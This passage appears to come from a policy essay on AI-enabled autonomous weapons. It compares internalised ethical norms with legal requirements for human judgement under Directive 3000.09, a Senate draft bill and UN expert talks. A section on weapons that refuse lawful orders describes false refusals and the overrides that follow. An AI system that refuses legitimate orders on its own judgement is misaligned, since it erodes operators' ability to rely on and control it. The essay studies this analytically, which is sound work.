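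Mercy can also get people killed. Heller recalls British soldiers at Anzio, in Italy, who could have shot a German soldier enjoying the spring weather but scared him off instead. Their sergeant told them they should have killed him, because his friends would now learn where the British trenches were.

Designers could also restrict a weapon more than the law requires, for example by letting it attack only people who are firing. That rule might spare many more people than occasional mercy does. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that such a weapon would weaken their argument, and that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh it. But this restriction would not restore the chance that someone changes his mind for a reason nobody planned. That chance is probably small in a firefight and larger for a guard who watches the same people for days.

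### When a weapon refuses a lawful order

In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) describes a dilemma. If a weapon only follows its programming, its operators are to blame for actions they may be unable to predict. But if it can truly reflect on its orders, it may disagree with them, so nobody can rely on it. The appeals court in the Anthropic case gave weight to a similar fear.

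Even a fairly accurate weapon could refuse too often, because most orders are lawful. Suppose it receives 1,000 orders, five of them unlawful, and refuses 90% of the unlawful orders and 2% of the lawful ones. It will then refuse four or five unlawful orders and about 20 lawful ones. After a few weeks, its users may assume that every refusal is an error and override it without checking the order.

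A weapon that wrongly refuses to fire usually just delays a planned attack, but when a ship is defending itself, the same mistake could sink it. Requiring two people to approve an override suits the planned attack but takes too long for the ship. The ship's gun should therefore have few grounds for refusing, such as a friendly identification signal, while a drone that hunts people should have many. If the drone's commander can override every refusal alone, its norms are only a warning. The warning still has some value because an investigator can later ask why the commander ignored it.

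### What soldiers would stop learning

In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) argues that soldiers may lose the skill of judging when to hold fire if machines take over the decision. Following Aristotle, she argues that people acquire virtues by practice, first under the guidance of someone who already has them, so soldiers learn restraint by facing the decision repeatedly. She calls the loss of this skill moral deskilling and thinks it remains a danger even when a person stays on the loop. Vallor also argues that soldiers' virtue separates war from criminal violence and makes it easier for enemies to live together afterwards.

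She accepts that whether a technology removes skills is an empirical question, and that computers have given many workers more demanding jobs. Evidence from other professions suggests the risk is real. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots' basic control of the aircraft was mostly intact, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and recognising faults. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctors found a growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed.

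Neither study measured moral skill. Güneysu's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* offers signature strikes as a closer case, because remote crews relied on sensors and patterns in data to decide whom to kill. But people still made those decisions, and the harm could have come from bad policy or bad intelligence. The case does not show that the crews had once judged better.

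Some evidence points against Vallor. American soldiers who had seen more combat in Iraq were more likely to mistreat civilians, and Israeli soldiers behaved worse the longer they served among Palestinians. Practice in war can therefore teach cruelty as well as restraint. Vallor's view may account for this, because it requires a good example and soldiers learn from whoever is leading them. The evidence also supports teaching restraint in realistic exercises rather than leaving soldiers to learn it in combat.

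How much practice in mercy soldiers would lose to machines depends on the weapon. The crew of a missile-defence gun gets little, because it shoots at missiles, but a platoon that patrols a town gets a great deal. Replacing that platoon with a drone would also take the practice away from future commanders. Omand wants experienced officers to set the weights, and most of today's officers learned what a civilian death means by leading soldiers or by hearing from those who did. If drones do the patrolling for 20 years, the officers who then set the weights may never have had to decide whether to shoot someone.

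## What human judgement do current rules require?

Suppose a company offers the Pentagon a tank-hunting drone that flies without a radio link, so nobody can supervise it in flight, but tests have somehow established that it reliably follows its norms. Current American policy would probably let the Pentagon buy it after two rounds of senior approval. A law that a Senate committee has proposed would probably rule it out. Diplomats at the UN have agreed on a text that governments could read as allowing or forbidding the drone.

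### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the U.S. Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

The phrase cannot mean that a person must approve each attack, because the same directive explains how to get permission for weapons that choose and attack targets without further human input. A commander can exercise the judgement beforehand, when setting the weapon's limits. An official said in Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive sets requirements and does not prohibit any particular weapon.

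The Pentagon has described its directive as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. If that means an operator approves each attack, the directive does not require it.

Because the demand for human judgement is so flexible, much of the constraint on these weapons comes from testing and senior review. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't finish within those limits, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The tank-hunting drone can't contact an operator, but it could break off by itself, so a reliable norm of doing so would help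 it comply.

The directive requires the Pentagon to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It sets no maximum error rate and leaves officials to set the thresholds. A weapon needs more failure-free trials to show that it meets a stricter threshold.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it acts in unintended ways. A substantial change to the weapon's software, targets or operating environment requires a new review. For a weapon with learned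 norms, someone would have to decide how much retraining counts as substantial.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the testing requirements or the duty to obey the law of war.

The tank-hunting drone could pass all this without a live supervisor, but two other requirements might cause trouble. Operators must receive clear feedback on the weapon's status, and the Pentagon must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed AI system that behaves in unintended ways. Once the drone is out of contact, it can't report its status or receive an order to stop. Officials might accept an automatic shutdown instead, or they might insist on a communications link.

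Even if the drone were accepted, its norms would replace only the person supervising its flight. People would still have to test it, approve it twice and decide where to send it.

### The exemption for defence against fast attacks

The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from the senior review if they defend bases, ships and vehicles with people in them against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack uses so many missiles or drones that it may overwhelm the defence. A gun like the Phalanx fits this exemption well. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

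These exemptions apply only to weapons that attack "materiel", meaning equipment. The directive does not exclude equipment with people inside, so the exemptions probably cover firing at a crewed aircraft, as Patriot crews mistakenly did in 2003.

An operator must also be able to stop the weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". With ten seconds to respond to a supersonic missile, an operator might prevent a second mistaken shot but probably not the first. The exemption therefore depends on supervision in a situation where supervision achieves least. A better reason for the exemption is that these weapons have a narrow task and their targets are usually easy to tell apart from civilian objects.

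A ship's gun with excellent norms but no operator would lose the exemption and need the full senior review, while the same gun with worse norms would avoid the review if a sailor sat beside it with a switch. The distinction has some justification, because the sailor can at least stop the gun from repeating a mistake. But a navy cannot earn the exemption through better software, even software good enough to leave the sailor with nothing to do.

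### The revised targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, which sets out how the American military decides what to attack. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which AI does so while people monitor it. It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

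This forecast does not authorise any weapon, and Directive 3000.09 still applies. The chapter also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and makes commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. The published extracts set no standard for individual weapons, so the tank-hunting drone cannot be assessed against them.

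The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That is hard to reconcile with the Phalanx, a gun that can select and fire at targets automatically, unless the Pentagon does not count the gun's older software as AI.

### The president's order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. By early December no new version appeared to be public, although the Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 text therefore remains the best available guide.

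The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives some idea of what a new version might contain. It is meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and it requires military AI to be steerable and controllable. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action "as needed".

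Steerability is close to building norms into a weapon, and controllability is a form of oversight. The memorandum requires both, so neither can substitute for the other. But it does not require anyone to watch the weapon live. Studying the results of the drone's first mission and then grounding the rest of the fleet might count as corrective action, though it would come too late for anyone the first drone had wrongly killed.

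The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system without official approval. Given the dispute with Anthropic, this is clearly meant to ensure that a weapon's norms would be ones the government accepts.

A week after Trump signed the order, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. In a letter (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), he wrote that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident in an allied country, hoping the ally would then close its bases to American forces. If he is right, enemies have a reason to look for flaws in a weapon's norms, even flaws that do not help them on the battlefield.

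### What Congress proposed and what its watchdog found

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill on 10 June. The draft would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and explain it in more detail. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), autonomous weapons would have to:

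- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an attack
- include a fail-safe that lets people take manual control
- give the people in control enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets.

The ship's gun would pass easily. The tank-hunting drone would probably fail, however good its norms, because nobody could supervise it or take control. A similar drone with a radio might pass even if the enemy later jammed the link, since the requirements concern whether a weapon allows supervision and control, not what happens on every mission.

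The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology, and its only categorical ban is on AI decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses, which would help engineers find faults but would not by itself give an error rate.

Much would still depend on testing. The draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

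In October the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, gave a rare account of how the Pentagon's AI projects follow its guidelines. It questioned one official from each of ten projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance.

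| What officials reported | Projects (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Their team had identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 |
| The project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's "responsible AI" principles | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

Identifying risks is a good sign, since every such project has some. The other two answers are more worrying, but they do not show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. Ten projects out of more than 300 also provide little evidence about the rest.

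The staffing figures are stronger evidence of a problem. The Pentagon division that helps teach these principles could employ ten people, but in February it had filled only three of those posts, about one person for every hundred projects. The Pentagon accepted the watchdog's recommendation to address the shortage but had not acted on it by 22 October. In January Hegseth had said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

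A country that does not require a person to approve each attack has to rely more on testing and monitoring. If these are also weak, a weapon's norms may be all that protects civilians, and nobody will know how good those norms are.

### What the UN experts agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. On 4 September 2026, after three years of talks, their expert group adopted a set of non-binding "elements" for a possible future instrument.

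The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised them a few days later. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of that meeting, the text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that the law of war applies, and requires control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with that law. It also requires that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

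A United Nations transcript of the final day shows that, before the group adopted the description, In den Bosch said it depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. The description covers a weapon that picks its own targets from a general class, such as tanks, but not one sent against a particular formation that its users have identified. This is close to the American distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and the description would cover the tank-hunting drone.

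Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that, in its last days, the text lost references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It blames Russia and the United States, among others, for the cuts.

Some cuts had a more technical explanation. When In den Bosch removed one paragraph on 3 September, he said that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Austria regretted the cut and said that the paragraph had covered manufacturing.

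The Washington Post reported that the final text no longer requires a person to verify an AI-selected target before the weapon strikes, according to *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, a summary by the Ukrainian agency UNN. This is the most important cut for the tank-hunting drone. Human Rights Watch does not mention it, but Panama's delegate complained that the text had lost practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, which fits the Post's account.

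The drone would have failed under that requirement, because nobody checks the tanks it finds, but it might pass without it. Existing law still requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify its target, but a government could argue that choosing a well-tested weapon and a suitable area is enough.

Other delegations' comments suggest that such an argument could succeed. Italy's delegate said that people can exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Türkiye stated for the record that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct human control. One government's reading does not bind the others, but Türkiye made its reading a condition of joining the consensus.

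The other cuts are also a loss for anyone who wants to rely on internalised norms. The final text no longer mentions design and development, the stages when engineers build norms into a weapon, or the reliability and predictability that would make those norms worth trusting. It therefore requires less of the human supervisor and adds no requirements for the machine.

### What governments want

| Government or group | New binding rules | The human role |
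|---|---|---|
| United States | Wants several more years of expert work on how existing law applies | Prefers a flexible standard of human judgement |
| Russia | Opposes them, because it considers existing law sufficient | Accepts human control, but wants each state to decide its form |
| China | Supports developing rules within the Convention by consensus | Did not address it in its short statement in September |
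| United Kingdom | Wants further work with broad support; did not ask for a treaty in September | Wants language that is legally and operationally sound |
| Austria, South Africa and Switzerland | Want negotiations on the basis of the experts' text | Austria wants people always to remain in control |
| Red Cross | Wants a binding treaty | Wants human judgement and control, and a ban on targeting people |

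In March the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute. In September it accepted a text that contains both control and human judgement, and praised its explanation of them. American officials argue that no single standard suits every weapon, since a system that shoots down drones may need less human input than one that attacks targets in a city. They also argue that fixed standards would disadvantage their forces against enemies who ignore such standards.

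The first argument is sound, but it does not rule out binding standards. A treaty could set different levels of control for different tasks, as Amoroso and Tamburrini propose. The second argument is somewhat persuasive, though it applies to most of the law of war.

Russia goes further than the United States. Its delegate told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, much as Heller argues. But if each state decides for itself what human control means, Russia could declare that programming a drone before launch is enough. The tank-hunting drone would then meet the requirement, and a drone with poor norms might too.

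The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would regulate what the weapon may attack. Its August paper proposes banning weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The rule would make such a weapon illegal even if its norms were perfect. The ICRC is concerned that police might adopt these weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. It is also concerned that armed groups might acquire or modify the weapons, and good norms would not help if someone removed them.

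The Red Cross would also limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. A December 2025 draft included this restriction, but it had been removed by July.

### The November conference

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules. Of these, 70 were parties to the Convention. They made up 55% of its members, but a single objection can stop an agreement there. Before the Convention's Review Conference in November, Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty.

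The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The group may recommend a binding protocol, but it has no mandate to negotiate one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

Supporters of a treaty could instead pursue one through the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. In October one of its committees approved a resolution in which 163 states called for the negotiation of an instrument. A treaty negotiated there would not need the consent of Russia or the United States, but it would bind them only if they joined. In September, India, South Korea and South Africa warned against moving the talks or setting up rival ones.

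### Rules about people and rules about results

The target matters under only some of these rules. The table compares the tank-hunting drone with a version that hunts enemy fighters. Both have reliable norms and no live supervisor.

| Rule or proposal | What it mainly regulates | Drone that hunts tanks | Drone that hunts people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law of war | The attack's effects and the care people take beforehand | Could pass | Could pass only if it reliably spares the wounded and those who surrender |
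| Directive 3000.09 | Testing and approval, with a flexible human role | Could pass after two senior reviews | Could pass after the same reviews |
| Senate committee's draft | The human role during use, as well as testing | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| UN experts' text | Compliance with the law, with a loosely defined human role | Could pass | Could pass if it can comply with the law |
| Red Cross proposal | Permitted targets and the human role | Unclear, because nobody can supervise it | Fails |

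All of these texts regulate more than the result. The law of war comes closest to regulating only the result, but even it places its duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks. A weapon's norms can help those people comply but cannot relieve them of their duties.

Rules about results, such as limits on error rates, address what matters to civilians, which is whether the weapon kills them, but they are harder to enforce than rules that require a communication link. Outsiders can check for a link by opening up a captured weapon, as Ukraine did with Russia's V2U drones. To check error rates, they would need test records from the government that built the weapon. However, a link does not guarantee much judgement, since the person at the other end may be approving a target every 20 seconds.
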